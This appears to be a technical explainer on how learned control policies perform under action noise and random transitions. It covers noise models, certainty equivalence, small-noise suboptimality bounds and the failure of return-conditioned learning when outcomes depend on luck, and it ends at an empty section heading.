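# How learned control policies hold up under action noise and random transitions, and how this is tested

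## What is action noise, and what does it mean for a policy to withstand it?

A control policy is a rule that determines what a machine does next from what it observes. Engineers long wrote such rules by hand, whereas a learned policy is derived from data and today usually takes the form of a neural network's weights. Learned policies play video games and control simulated walking robots and real robot arms. Most training takes place in settings where the machine carries out every command exactly. Real motors have slack and friction, so the executed action differs somewhat from the commanded one. Action noise is the random part of this difference. The machine's surroundings can also change unpredictably. Researchers study how much performance a policy loses to action noise, which learning methods make the loss worse, and how much of it any controller would suffer.

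### The control loop

For example, suppose a motorised cart on a straight rail must stay at a mark. A sensor reads the cart's position x, in centimetres from the mark, ten times a second. After each reading, the policy turns x into a command a, which is the distance to move, and the cart moves.

The state s is everything about the present that affects the future, which for this cart is just x. The action is written a. The reward is each step's score: 1 if the cart ends the step within 1 cm of the mark, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon and is 50 here. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s; without noise, the cart lands at x + a with certainty. The policy π(a | s) may also be random, though many policies return a single action. Together, all these parts except the policy make up a Markov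 decision process, the standard model in the field. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action.

A policy's performance J(π) is its expected total reward over an episode. Many papers, including *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead sum rewards over an infinite horizon and reduce later ones by a discount factor γ. The cart's performance is easier to read as a percentage, where 100 means that every step ended within 1 cm of the mark.

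*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) sorts the main methods for learning a policy by their teaching signal. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a person drives the cart with a hand control while a computer records positions and commands, and the network learns to reproduce the person's command at each position. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that reward is often unavailable or unused in imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the cart tries different commands and collects reward, and the algorithm makes the commands that led to high reward more likely. Offline reinforcement learning also uses reward but allows no trials. It learns from a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and next states. Its algorithms tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from the log, so they usually keep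 the policy close to the logged actions.

### Kinds of action noise

Write ã for the action that the machine executes. The common models of noise differ in how they get from a to ã.

| Kind | Executed action ã | Typical physical story |
|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian | a + η, with η normal, mean 0, standard deviation σ | jitter in the motors |
| Additive uniform | a + η, with η equally likely anywhere in [−b, b] | jitter with a hard limit |
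| Proportional | a + δ·a, with δ uniform in [−k, k], separately for each motor | a motor that delivers too much or too little |
| Constant bias | a + c, with c fixed | wear, a badly calibrated joint |
| Random replacement | a with probability 1 − p, otherwise any allowed action, all equally likely | a corrupted command |
| Repetition | a with probability 1 − p, otherwise the action executed one step earlier | a command that arrives late |

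*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the Gaussian, uniform and bias forms of noise to robot foundation models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It also added two faults, each with a probability of 5%, in which a component of the command jumps to an extreme value or spikes by a fixed amount. The paper uses σ for the standard deviation of Gaussian noise, the half-width of a uniform interval and the size of a bias, so values of σ can't be compared directly across the three forms. For example, uniform noise with a half-width of 0.04 has a standard deviation of only 0.023.

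The choice of noise model matters more than is apparent from the table. Proportional noise vanishes when the command is zero, so it doesn't affect a cart resting at its target, and it disturbs a policy that moves gently less than one that moves abruptly. Additive noise affects both policies equally. Random replacement ignores the size of the command and can turn a small correction into a large movement. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a paper on how to test programs that play Atari games, criticizes random replacement for this. In the game Q\*bert, the player loses a life by hopping off the pyramid, and random replacement can force that hop at any moment. Under repetition, which the paper calls sticky actions and proposes as a test standard, the player can stop pressing before the edge and will probably stay on.

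### Action noise as a change in the dynamics

Noise in the commands amounts to a different world with perfect commands. Let C(ã | a) be the probability that the command a comes out as ã. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a set of randomised Atari games, write the new transition function as

P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ C(ã | a) · P(s′ | s, ã), summed over all ã.

When the policy chooses a, the probability of reaching s′ is the original transition probability averaged over the actions the machine may execute. For continuous actions, this average is an integral instead of a sum. For example, a cart that would land at x + a without noise lands at a position drawn from a Gaussian with mean x + a and standard deviation σ. Rewards that depend on the executed action are averaged in the same way. Any theorem about policies under random transitions therefore also applies to policies under action noise.

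With repetition, the executed action depends on the previous one, so the previous executed action has to be included in the state before the formula applies. (Barsainyan and colleagues label one of their formulas "sticky actions", but both the formula and their code describe random replacement.) The formula also assumes that the noise is drawn afresh at every step. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) apply proportional noise to the joints of simulated walking robots, but they draw δ once per episode and keep it fixed. This is like giving the robot slightly weaker or stronger motors for the whole episode, and a policy with a memory could in principle infer how strong they are.

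Many random transitions, however, cannot be rewritten as action noise. This is possible only when some command could have produced the same result. A gust that shifts the cart 1 cm along the rail qualifies, because the motor could have done that, and in this model the gust is indistinguishable from a motor error. A gust that tips the cart off the rail does not qualify, and neither does another player moving the mark. *STORI* gives examples from games that no joystick movement could produce. In Breakout, a brick sometimes survives a direct hit, and in BankHeist, the robber occasionally ends up in another city.

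Researchers differ on what counts as a disturbance to the action rather than to the environment. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) treats a sudden push, or even a heavier robot, as a disturbance to the action. Guo and colleagues classify pushes as disturbances to the environment, because an outside push of 200 newtons is not an error in the control signal. By the test above, either classification can be right, depending on whether the motors could have matched the push.

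### Neighbouring problems

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a test suite of more than sixty control tasks, separates disturbances by whether they enter the loop at the observation, at the action or in the environment.

Sensor noise changes what the policy observes. If a policy cancels whatever offset it reads, a reading that is 1 cm too high makes its movement 1 cm off, just as action noise could. But if a policy ignores its sensor, sensor noise has no effect on it, while action noise still has its full effect. A policy can also reduce sensor noise by averaging several readings, but averaging can't undo a movement that has already happened.

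Exploration noise can have the same formula as action noise, but it serves a different purpose. During training, many reinforcement learning algorithms sometimes replace the chosen action with a random one to try other actions that might work. The engineer controls that randomness and can switch it off for the test.

Changes to physical parameters, such as a heavier cart or a longer robot torso, alter the dynamics in the same way at every step. The new dynamics are unfamiliar to the policy but not necessarily random.

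In a worst-case attack, an adversary chooses the disturbance, which may stay within the same limits as random noise. Tessler and colleagues study two versions. In the first, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability α. In the second, the machine executes a weighted average of the two actions, with weight α on the adversary's and 1 − α on the policy's. An adversary can do more damage than random noise because random errors partly cancel over time. Suppose the cart's policy never corrects anything, and each step adds an error of at most 0.1 cm. After 50 steps of uniform noise, the cart is typically about 0.4 cm from the mark, but an adversary who always pushes the same way moves it 5 cm off. A policy's results under attack are therefore little guide to how it performs under ordinary noise.

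### Near-determinism

Several guarantees for learned policies hold only if the world is almost free of randomness. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the definition that this subject needs. Dynamics are near-deterministic with parameter ε if there are fixed functions T and r such that, at every state and action,

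P( s′ ≠ T(s, a) or reward ≠ r(s, a) | s, a ) ≤ ε.

Each action in each state has one standard outcome, and a different outcome occurs with probability at most ε. The starting state can be arbitrarily random.

This ε measures how often the outcome departs, not how far. That works well when the noise replaces the commanded action with a random one. In *STORI*'s version of Breakout, this happens with probability 0.3, and the random action matches the commanded one a quarter of the time, so ε is at most 0.225 in an otherwise deterministic game. ε is a poor measure of Gaussian noise because, however small σ is, the cart has zero probability of landing at exactly x + a, or at any other position named in advance, so ε equals 1. A guarantee stated in terms of ε is therefore empty for a motor with a micrometre of jitter, even where the jitter seems harmless.

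A small ε per step can also add up. With ε = 0.01, up to 40% of 50-step episodes contain at least one departure.

### Three quantities, and two kinds of loss

The obvious way to test a policy is to run it with and without noise and look at the drop. That compares two quantities: J₀(π), the policy's performance without noise, and J_σ(π), its performance with noise. Judging the policy takes a third, J*_σ, the best performance that any policy could reach under the same noise. With J*₀ for the best performance without noise, the whole shortfall splits in two:

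J*₀ − J_σ(π) = [J*₀ − J*_σ] + [J*_σ − J_σ(π)].

The first bracket is the unavoidable loss caused by the noise itself, and the second is the loss a better policy would have avoided.

For action noise, the unavoidable loss is never negative, provided the noise produces only actions the machine could also have taken on command. A policy with noisy commands then behaves like a randomised policy without noise, and no randomised policy beats the best noise-free policy. With random events from outside, the loss can be negative, since a favourable gust can take the cart somewhere its motor could not.

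The cart example shows how misleading the drop in score can be on its own. The cart starts each episode at the mark, the noise is Gaussian, and each score is the expected percentage of steps that end within 1 cm of the mark.

| Policy | σ | Score without noise | Score with noise | Best possible with noise | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels its offset at every step (a = −x) | 2 cm | 100 | 38 | 38 | 0 |
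| Never moves (a = 0) | 0.1 cm | 100 | 94 | 100 | 6 |
| Cancels, but aims 1.1 cm to one side (a = 1.1 − x) | 2 cm | 0 | 33 | 38 | 5 |

The policy that cancels its offset loses 62 percentage points in success rate even though nothing is wrong with it, because each error occurs after the policy has issued its command. The most a policy can do is centre the distribution of outcomes on the target, and only 38% of a bell curve with σ = 2 cm lies within 1 cm of its centre.

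The policy that never moves loses only 6 points, but all of them are avoidable. Its errors accumulate because it never corrects them, so over 100 steps its score falls to 85, while the best possible score stays at 100. Without noise, this policy performs perfectly. The cart starts at the mark and never leaves it, so the learner has no reason to prefer a = −x to a = 0, and noise-free training may well produce either.

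In the last row, the noise raises the score because it sometimes pushes a badly aimed cart into the right place. Someone who looked only at the drop in score would rank this policy the most robust of the three.

J*_σ should be the best score among only those policies that observe what the tested policy observes and command the same motors. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that one can always rewrite a random world as a deterministic one with a hidden random input, drawn before the episode starts. A policy that could see that input would know each error in advance, cancel it, and keep the cart at 100 whatever σ was. Compared with that policy, every loss would count as avoidable, which makes the comparison useless. More generally, Jiang observes that a fixed policy's expected score does not depend on where one draws the line between agent and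 environment, while the best achievable score does.

J*_σ can be calculated in one line for the cart, but nobody can compute it exactly for a walking robot. Any other policy with the same sensors and motors gives a lower bound on it through its score under the same noise. If that score is higher than the tested policy's, the tested policy's avoidable loss is at least the difference.

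## How much should noise cost, and when does a plan made without noise stay best?

A short argument limits what noise can cost in any task, and for simple systems the exact cost is easy to calculate.

### A bound for replaced actions

Suppose that noise replaces each action with probability p, independently at every step, and that each reward lies between 0 and 1. Run the same policy twice from the same start, once with noise and once without. In an otherwise deterministic world, the two runs are identical until the first replacement. If that comes at step t, the noisy run can lose at most the rewards from step t to the end, which total H − t + 1. The chance that the first replacement comes at step t is at most p. Summing over all steps gives

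J₀(π) − J_p(π) ≤ p · [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = pH(H + 1)/2.

For p = 0.01 and H = 100, the bound is 50.5 out of a possible 100. This is somewhat loose, because late in an episode the first replacement has probably already happened. Using the exact chance of a first replacement at step t, p(1 − p)^(t−1), lowers the bound to 37.2. A task reaches this bound if it gives a reward of 1 per step until the first replaced action and nothing afterwards, like walking a tightrope. The argument also holds when transitions are random, as long as both runs use the same random draws.

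In most tasks, noise does less damage. Suppose the policy recovers within k steps, so replacing an action affects only the reward at that step and the next k − 1. A step can then lose reward only if noise replaced one of the last k actions, which has probability at most pk. The expected loss over the episode is therefore at most pHk. With k = 5, this bound is 5 out of 100. For a policy that never recovers, noise would have to be ten times rarer to give the same bound.

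The noise rate p multiplies both bounds, but the recovery time can range from one step to the whole episode, so it usually affects the loss more. Recovery time matters even more in long episodes. If H doubles to 200, the bound for the policy that recovers goes from 5 to 10, while the sharper bound for the policy that doesn't goes from 37 to 114. The same quadratic growth with H appears in imitation learning, where the errors come from the policy's own mistakes instead of replaced actions.

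The bound limits the total loss of the best noise-free policy, but it doesn't separate the avoidable part from the unavoidable part. Like guarantees stated in terms of ε, it also gives no useful limit for Gaussian noise, where a bound has to account for the size of the errors.

### A system with an exact answer

Consider a system whose deviation from its target, x, follows

x′ = 1.1x + u + w.

Here x is the deviation from the target, u is the action, and w is additive action noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Without control, x grows by 10% per step, much as a tilting pole falls faster the further it leans. The cost of each step is x² + u², which penalizes both deviation and effort, and the best policy has the lowest total cost.

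Start without noise. The lowest possible future cost from x has the form Px², for some number P. The best command minimises the current cost plus the future cost:

x² + u² + P(1.1x + u)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Kx, where the gain K = 1.1P/(1 + P) sets how strongly the controller corrects. With this u, the total must equal Px², so P² − 1.21P − 1 = 0, which gives P ≈ 1.77 and K ≈ 0.70.

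With noise, the expected future cost becomes

E[P(1.1x + u + w)²] = P(1.1x + u)² + Pσ².

The noise adds Pσ² to the cost whatever the controller does, so the command that was best without noise is still best. In the long run, the average cost is about 1.77σ² per step, all of it unavoidable.

The table compares this policy with three others, all starting at x = 0.

| Policy | Standard deviation of x after 20 steps | Long-run average cost per step |
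|---|---|---|
| Best gain (u = −0.70x) | 1.09σ | 1.77σ² |
| Cancels the whole deviation (u = −1.1x) | 1.00σ | 2.21σ² |
| Corrects weakly (u = −0.2x) | 2.3σ | 5.47σ² |
| Open-loop plan (u = 0) | 14.5σ | grows without limit |

As with the cart that starts at its mark, these policies perform identically in a noise-free test. With noise, cancelling the whole deviation keeps x closest to the target but uses too much effort, and 0.44σ² of its cost is avoidable. The open-loop plan does far worse because the system multiplies each old error by 1.1 at every later step. After 20 steps the variance is σ²(1 + 1.21 + … + 1.21¹⁹), or about 211σ². With the best gain, the multiplier is 1.1 − 0.70 = 0.40, so old errors shrink quickly. A policy that commits to a block of actions lets errors grow as they do under the open-loop plan until the block ends.

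The general version of this result is the certainty-equivalence principle, under which a controller for a linear system with quadratic costs and independent additive noise may choose its commands as if the future were certain. The policy still reacts to each disturbance, so it differs from playing out a fixed sequence of commands, as Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*. The noise-free feedback law, meaning the rule that gives a command for every state, stays optimal under this noise.

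### Noise that grows with the command

Proportional noise breaks certainty equivalence. Suppose that the motor delivers (1 + δ)u instead of u + w, where δ has mean 0 and standard deviation s and changes randomly at every step. The expected future cost is now

P(1.1x + u)² + Ps²u².

The extra term depends on u, so noise increases the penalty on large commands and the best policy uses smaller ones. In the example, the best gain falls from 0.70 to 0.63 at s = 0.5 and to 0.48 at s = 1.

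The noise-free gain does almost as well as the best gain when s is small. When δ is uniform between −100% and +100%, s is about 0.58, and the noise-free gain's cost is only about 2% higher than the best gain's. At s = 1, it is 35% higher. Above about s = 1.3, the expected squared deviation grows without limit under the noise-free gain, although a gentler gain can still control the system up to about s = 2.2.

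*Stochastic HJB Equations* (Krener, 2018) derives the equation that replaces the usual one for P in larger linear systems with this kind of noise. *Stabilizing Rate of Stochastic Linear Systems with Multiplicative Noise* (2025) studies the related problem of how fast feedback can shrink the deviation, and reduces it to a nonlinear matrix eigenvalue problem. In the scalar example, the best policy for shrinking the deviation multiplies its expected square by 1.21s²/(1 + s²) per step, and this factor reaches 1 at the limit of 2.2.

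### Small noise in smooth systems

Real robots aren't linear. Gravity pulls on a pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle, and a car's sideways motion depends on its heading. In 1971, the mathematician Wendell Fleming worked out how well the noise-free feedback law does in such systems when the noise is small. Fleming's model is

dx = f(x) dt + g(x)u dt + σ dw,

where f describes how the system moves by itself, g describes how strongly the command acts, and w is continuous random jitter. Parunandi and Chakravorty (2019), in *T-PFC*, write out the expected costs that Fleming obtained under noise:

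- best policy: φ + σ²θ + σ⁴χ
- noise-free feedback law: φ + σ²θ + σ⁴χ′

The term φ is the cost without noise. Noise adds the same σ²θ to the cost of both policies, and their costs differ only in the σ⁴ term. Halving σ therefore cuts the unavoidable loss to about a quarter and the avoidable loss to about a sixteenth.

Messerer and colleagues prove the result for systems that move in discrete steps. Let Q(x, u) be the expected cost of giving command u in state x and acting optimally afterwards. They expand the future cost in powers of the noise. The linear term averages to zero because the noise has mean 0, so noise changes Q, and with it the best command, only by an amount of order σ². Q is flat at its lowest point, so a command that misses that point by a distance d raises the expected cost by about ½Q″d², where Q″ is the curvature of Q with respect to u. The noise-free command misses it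 by a distance of order σ², so the loss is of order σ⁴. They extend the argument to the whole episode by working backwards from the last step.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The dynamics and costs are smooth functions.
- The noise is bounded, has mean 0 and is independent from step to step.
- The episode has a finite number of steps.
- Every state has a single best command, and Q curves upwards there.
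- Nothing limits the states or the commands.

Liptser, Runggaldier and Taksar's *Deterministic approximation for stochastic control problems* allows more general noise and shows that the best noise-free control becomes optimal in the limit as the noise shrinks.

The σ⁴ result assumes a single best command. Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control*, argue that this follows from smoothness when the command enters the dynamics linearly and the cost quadratically. They claim that any plan that meets the standard conditions for an optimum is then the unique best plan. That can't be right in general, because a pendulum hanging at rest can swing up clockwise or anticlockwise at the same cost. If swinging up is worthwhile, there are two best plans, and the σ⁴ result doesn't cover states with such ties.

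Fleming also acknowledged that computing the noise-free feedback law for every state is itself intractable for most robots. Model predictive control avoids this computation. At each step, a computer plans the rest of the task as if there were no noise, the robot executes only the first command, and the computer plans again from the state the robot reaches. The controller follows the noise-free feedback law without computing it for every state, provided that each plan extends to the end of the task and the optimiser finds the best one.

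### What a learned policy has to get right

A learned policy may match the best noise-free commands along its usual path and still respond badly once noise pushes the system off that path. Mohamed and colleagues show that the cost without noise depends only on the commands along the noise-free path. The σ² term also depends on the linear feedback around that path, which is the nonlinear counterpart of the gain K. The rest of the policy affects only higher-order terms.

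A policy with the right path but the wrong gain can therefore have an avoidable loss of order σ², as two of the policies in the table do. Parunandi and Chakravorty prove that if the gain is also right, the loss is at most of order σ³, and Chakravorty's group later put it at σ⁴. A policy trained without noise can learn the right path but not the right gain, as in the cart example. A policy that learns by imitation can also make errors along the path, which can compound.

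### Tests from low to high noise

The σ⁴ result holds for sufficiently small noise but doesn't specify how small. Messerer and colleagues tested this on a system small enough to solve exactly. Its state follows ẋ = x + x³ + u for ten control steps, and the noise at each step is either +σ or −σ, so a computer can optimise over all 1,024 possible noise sequences. The controller has to hold x near 0, with a steep penalty below −0.1. At low noise, the avoidable loss grew as σ⁴, as predicted. For the larger starting values of x, it stopped following this pattern at around σ = 0.1. That noise level equals the distance from the target to the penalty zone, and Messerer and colleagues attribute the change to the sharp bend in the cost function at the edge of that zone.

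Mohamed and colleagues compared model predictive control, which plans without noise, with a numerical solution of the full noisy problem in two one-dimensional systems. Model predictive control did about as well as the supposedly optimal numerical solution, and sometimes better. A true optimum can't do worse on average, so the numerical solution, which used a grid of 200 states and estimated averages from random samples, must have contained errors. These errors outweighed whatever the numerical solution gained by accounting for noise, which supports planning without noise as a practical method.

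For larger robots, researchers compare approximate controllers instead. Parunandi and Chakravorty simulated a car-like robot driving among eight obstacles. Their controller plans once as if there were no noise, adds linear feedback around that plan, and replans only if the cost rises too far above the planned cost. It didn't need to replan until the standard deviation of the noise reached 25% of the maximum command. Its average cost was close to that of model predictive control over the noise levels they tested, and it used 4.5 seconds of computing time instead of 448.

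Mohamed, Chakravorty and Shell (2020), in *Experiments with Tractable Feedback in Robotic Planning under Uncertainty*, raised the noise much further. They ran 100 simulations at each level, both for one car and for three cars that had to avoid one another. They divide the noise levels into three regimes according to what the controller needs:

| Noise | Example (σ as a share of the maximum command) | What works |
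|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | One plan with linear feedback matches model predictive control |
| Medium | 70% | The controller also has to replan when the cost runs too far over the plan, with 2% as the usual threshold |
| High | above the medium range | Planning far ahead no longer helps |

At high noise, planning only 7 steps ahead worked about as well as planning to the end of the task, and for three cars it worked better. Model predictive control was the baseline in these tests, so matching it is proof of near-optimality only when the noise is small enough for the σ⁴ result to apply. The three-car result shows that some of model predictive control's own loss at high noise was avoidable.

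Success rates can make the same kind of controller look more fragile. *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Perspective on Optimal Control* (2026) reports 1,000 simulations each of swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The controller used a noise-free plan with linear feedback, and a run succeeded if the final state was within 0.1 of the target. Every run succeeded at noise levels up to 0.01, and the success rate fell at higher levels. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because no controller can correct the noise in the last step. With independent noise of 0.05 on all four state variables of the cart and pole, the last step alone makes at least 41% of runs fail under any controller.

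Chakravorty's group also compared this approach with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network to choose continuous actions. In *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Parunandi and colleagues (2020) estimated the dynamics from simulations, computed a noise-free plan, and added linear feedback. On simulated pendulums, swimmers and a fish, the plan with feedback finished closer to the target than DDPG at every noise level in the main comparison. For the pendulum, training took a third of a second, compared with 38 minutes for DDPG.

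Wang and colleagues then trained DDPG with noise on the pendulum and the cart-pole. Policies trained at a given noise level did no better at that level than policies trained at other levels. The σ⁴ result predicts little benefit from such training when the noise is small, but poor learning would produce the same outcome. DDPG had trouble converging at higher noise, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

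### When the safest route isn't the shortest

The argument for planning without noise fails when a small error can cause large, irreversible harm. Suppose a robot can take a 12-step path beside a cliff or a safe 16-step detour. Each step has a penalty of 1, and a fall has a penalty of 100. Without noise, the cliff path's total penalty is lower by 4.

Let q be the chance of slipping off at each exposed step. The expected cost of falling is

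100 · [1 − (1 − q)¹²].

The detour becomes the better choice when the expected loss from falls exceeds 4, at a q of about 0.34%. At q = 1%, that loss is 11.4, so the cliff path is 7.4 worse than the detour. Model predictive control doesn't fix this. It replans after every step, but always on the assumption that the robot won't slip, so the robot stays beside the cliff. Fast recovery from ordinary errors doesn't help either, because the robot can't recover from a fall.

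With Gaussian noise, the avoidable loss appears suddenly as σ grows. Suppose the robot walks 10 cm from the edge, returns to that line after each step, and falls if its sideways error exceeds 10 cm. The chance of slipping reaches 0.34% when σ is about 3.7 cm. At lower σ, the cliff path is still the better of the two routes and its avoidable loss is 0. The avoidable loss is about 20 at σ = 5 cm, which measurements at low noise would not reveal.

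In this example, noise is harmless as long as it is small compared with the distance to the edge. But the shortest path around an obstacle usually touches it, so that distance can be zero. If the noise-free plan runs exactly along the cliff edge, half of all sideways errors lead to a fall, however small σ is, and the robot is almost certain to fall within 12 steps. A path a few σ further from the edge would be nearly as short and would rarely lead to a fall, so the avoidable loss stays close to 100 even for tiny noise.

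Parunandi and Chakravorty's planner avoids this problem by giving each obstacle a smooth penalty that rises as the robot approaches, so the plan keeps some distance even though it ignores noise. Smooth penalties aren't enough when the movement itself changes abruptly. Mohamed and colleagues say their expansion fails, for example, for legged robots, whose dynamics switch when a foot touches the ground, and for cars that follow sharply kinked paths to park in tight spaces.

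## Why does learning from high-reward outcomes fail when outcomes depend on luck?

A robot can also learn from experience to take the cliff path. Suppose engineers log many walks along both routes, including falls, and train a policy to copy what the robot did in the episodes with the lowest penalty, which is 12. In all of those episodes, the robot followed the cliff without slipping. The policy therefore always takes the cliff path, even when slips are common enough to make the detour better. The falls don't affect the policy because none of them ended with a penalty of 12.

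### Requesting a high return

In a simple form of return-conditioned learning, a network learns to predict each logged action from the logged state and the return, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. To use the trained policy, an engineer chooses a target return. The network outputs an action for the current state and target, the robot executes it, and the program subtracts the resulting reward from the target before the next step.

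Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2019 as Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, so named because the network takes reward as an input instead of predicting it. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns from a fixed log using a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Its input also includes earlier states, actions and returns. The transformer seems to matter little, since a version called RvS, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), uses a small ordinary network and matches the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated walking tasks. Both methods are popular because supervised learning is simpler and more stable than most reinforcement learning.

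### The policy that unlimited data produces

Let β(a | s) be the probability that the policy that produced the log chose action a in state s, and let P(g | s, a) be the probability that the return g followed. With unlimited data, a perfect network outputs the share of each action among the logged cases with state s and return g. By Bayes' rule, that share is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

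So the learned policy is the logging policy, reweighted by how often each action led to the requested return.

The formula has two weaknesses when outcomes are random. First, it omits the expected return. An action that sometimes produces the requested return and otherwise ends in disaster keeps its weight, because the disasters have a different return from the one requested. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this as choosing actions with a high upper tail of returns instead of a high average. Second, the formula still includes β, so a bad action that is common in the log can outweigh a good one that is rare.

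Neither weakness matters in a deterministic world if the log contains the best possible return. Repeating the same actions from the same start in such a world always produces the same return, so a sequence that achieved the target once will achieve it again.

### The near-determinism theorem

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved how far this reasoning extends to a world that is almost deterministic. Write f(s) for the return requested in state s. They make three assumptions:

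- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a share α of the logged episodes achieve the requested return.
- **Near-determinism.** As defined earlier, departures from the standard outcome have probability at most ε.
- **Consistency.** The request falls by exactly the reward received, so f(s) = f(s′) + r.

If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the policy's expected return falls short of the request by at most

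ε(1/α + 2)H².

The 1/α comes from lucky episodes in the log. At most a fraction εH of logged episodes contain a departure from the standard outcome. Since a fraction α of episodes achieved the target, at most εH/α of the successful ones contain a departure. The policy copies successful episodes, so this also limits how often it copies actions that worked only through luck. Each such mistake lowers the return by at most H, the largest possible return, which gives εH²/α.

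The policy's own episodes can also go off course, with probability at most εH, and an episode that does loses at most H in reward. This expected loss of at most εH² enters the bound twice, giving the remaining 2εH², because going off course changes the rewards directly and also leads to states where the policy chooses different actions.

The best policy's return is also subject to noise, so comparing the learned policy with the best policy changes the 2 in the bound to a 3. This holds if the engineer sets the target return to what the best policy would earn if every step had its standard outcome. Choosing that target requires knowing the best achievable return in advance.

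For example, with ε = 0.001 and H = 50, the bound is 10 when half of the logged episodes achieve the target and 30 when a tenth do. When only 1% do, it is 255, which is useless because the return can't exceed 50. By the argument used earlier for replaced actions, the same departures can lower a fixed policy's return by at most about 1.3, so most of the bound comes from learning from lucky episodes.

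### A small ε with a rare good action

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with a one-step example that this loss can occur. At ε = 0.01, a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and a bad action does so with probability 0.01; otherwise the reward is 0. The policy that generated the logged data chose the good action only 1% of the time.

Out of 10,000 logged episodes, about 100 used the good action, and 99 of those had a return of 1. The other 9,900 used the bad action, and 99 of those also had a return of 1. The two actions are equally common among the episodes with this return, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 picks each half the time. Its average return is 0.50, while always choosing the good action would average 0.99. More data doesn't change these proportions. Conditioning on 0, the only other return in the log, makes the policy choose the bad action almost every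 time.

The loss depends on how rare the good action is in the log. In the table, ε is always 0.01 and the request is always 1.

| Good action's share of the log | Coverage α | Chance that the policy picks it | Expected reward | Shortfall from the request | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.108 | 92% | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.020 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
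| 0.1% | 0.011 | 9% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

All four worlds are equally close to deterministic, yet the avoidable loss ranges from 0.01 to 0.89. A small ε does not prevent a large loss when α is just as small. The bound is nearly exact in the last two rows, so a better proof couldn't improve it much in those cases.

Long tasks tend to make the coverage α small. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic four-state task in which any request that leads to good behaviour needs about 10^(H/2) logged episodes, where H is the number of steps, or about ten billion episodes for 20 steps. With coverage that low, even one departure in a million steps would make the bound useless.

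Filtered behaviour cloning, a simpler method that imitates only the episodes with the highest returns, has the same problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove essentially the same bound for it. In the example above, it keeps the 198 rewarded episodes and also picks each action half the time. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) reports that filtered cloning matches or beats the Decision Transformer on simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards, using less data and computation. These results are a good reason to prefer filtered cloning in deterministic tasks, but the method does not correct for luck.

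Luck can also cause a large loss when the good action is common. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a gambler with three options, each of which makes up a third of the log. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third also loses on average and never pays exactly 1. Two-thirds of the episodes with a return of 1 used the safe option, and one-third used the gamble. A policy that requests 1 therefore earns

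⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · (−2.5) = −0.17

on average, although the safe option would pay the requested amount every time. Coverage is a comfortable 50% here, and the loss comes from the large ε. Some methods that treat control as probabilistic inference, or that infer rewards from behaviour, make the same error of crediting an action with good luck.

### What dynamic programming needs instead

Dynamic programming, the basis of most older reinforcement learning methods, averages over luck before it compares actions. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, using the equation

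Q(s, a) = E[r + max Q(s′, a′)], with the maximum taken over a′.

Q averages over the reward and the next state, which the policy can't choose, and takes the maximum only over the policy's next action. In the two-action example, Q is 0.99 for the good action and 0.01 for the bad one, no matter how often each appears in the log.

This approach needs neither near-determinism nor a target return. The guarantee that Brandfonbrener and colleagues use for comparison has other conditions:

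- The log must cover what the best policy does. For every state and action, the best policy's frequency may be at most C times the frequency in the log.
- The network must be able to represent the values of the policies it considers, at least approximately.
- Applying the equation for a policy's values to any function the network can represent must give another function that it can represent, again approximately. This condition is called Bellman completeness.

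C is 100 in the two-action example because the best policy always takes an action that makes up 1% of the log. A large C means the learner needs more data to eliminate the resulting error, whereas the loss from luck in return-conditioned learning remains however much data there is.

Dynamic programming can also combine parts of different episodes. If one episode reaches a doorway and another goes from the doorway to the goal, the equation propagates the goal's value back through the doorway to the earlier states in the first episode. Return-conditioned learning generally can't do this, even in a deterministic world, because it labels each action with the return of the episode it came from.

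Dynamic programming's conditions on the network are hard to check, and its training can be unstable. In benchmark tests by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, return-conditioned learning could beat dynamic programming when a simulated robot hand learned to manipulate a pen from 25 human demonstrations. With 5,000 expert demonstrations, dynamic programming's performance recovered. These tasks were deterministic, so luck did not affect either result.

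### Conditioning on averages that exclude luck

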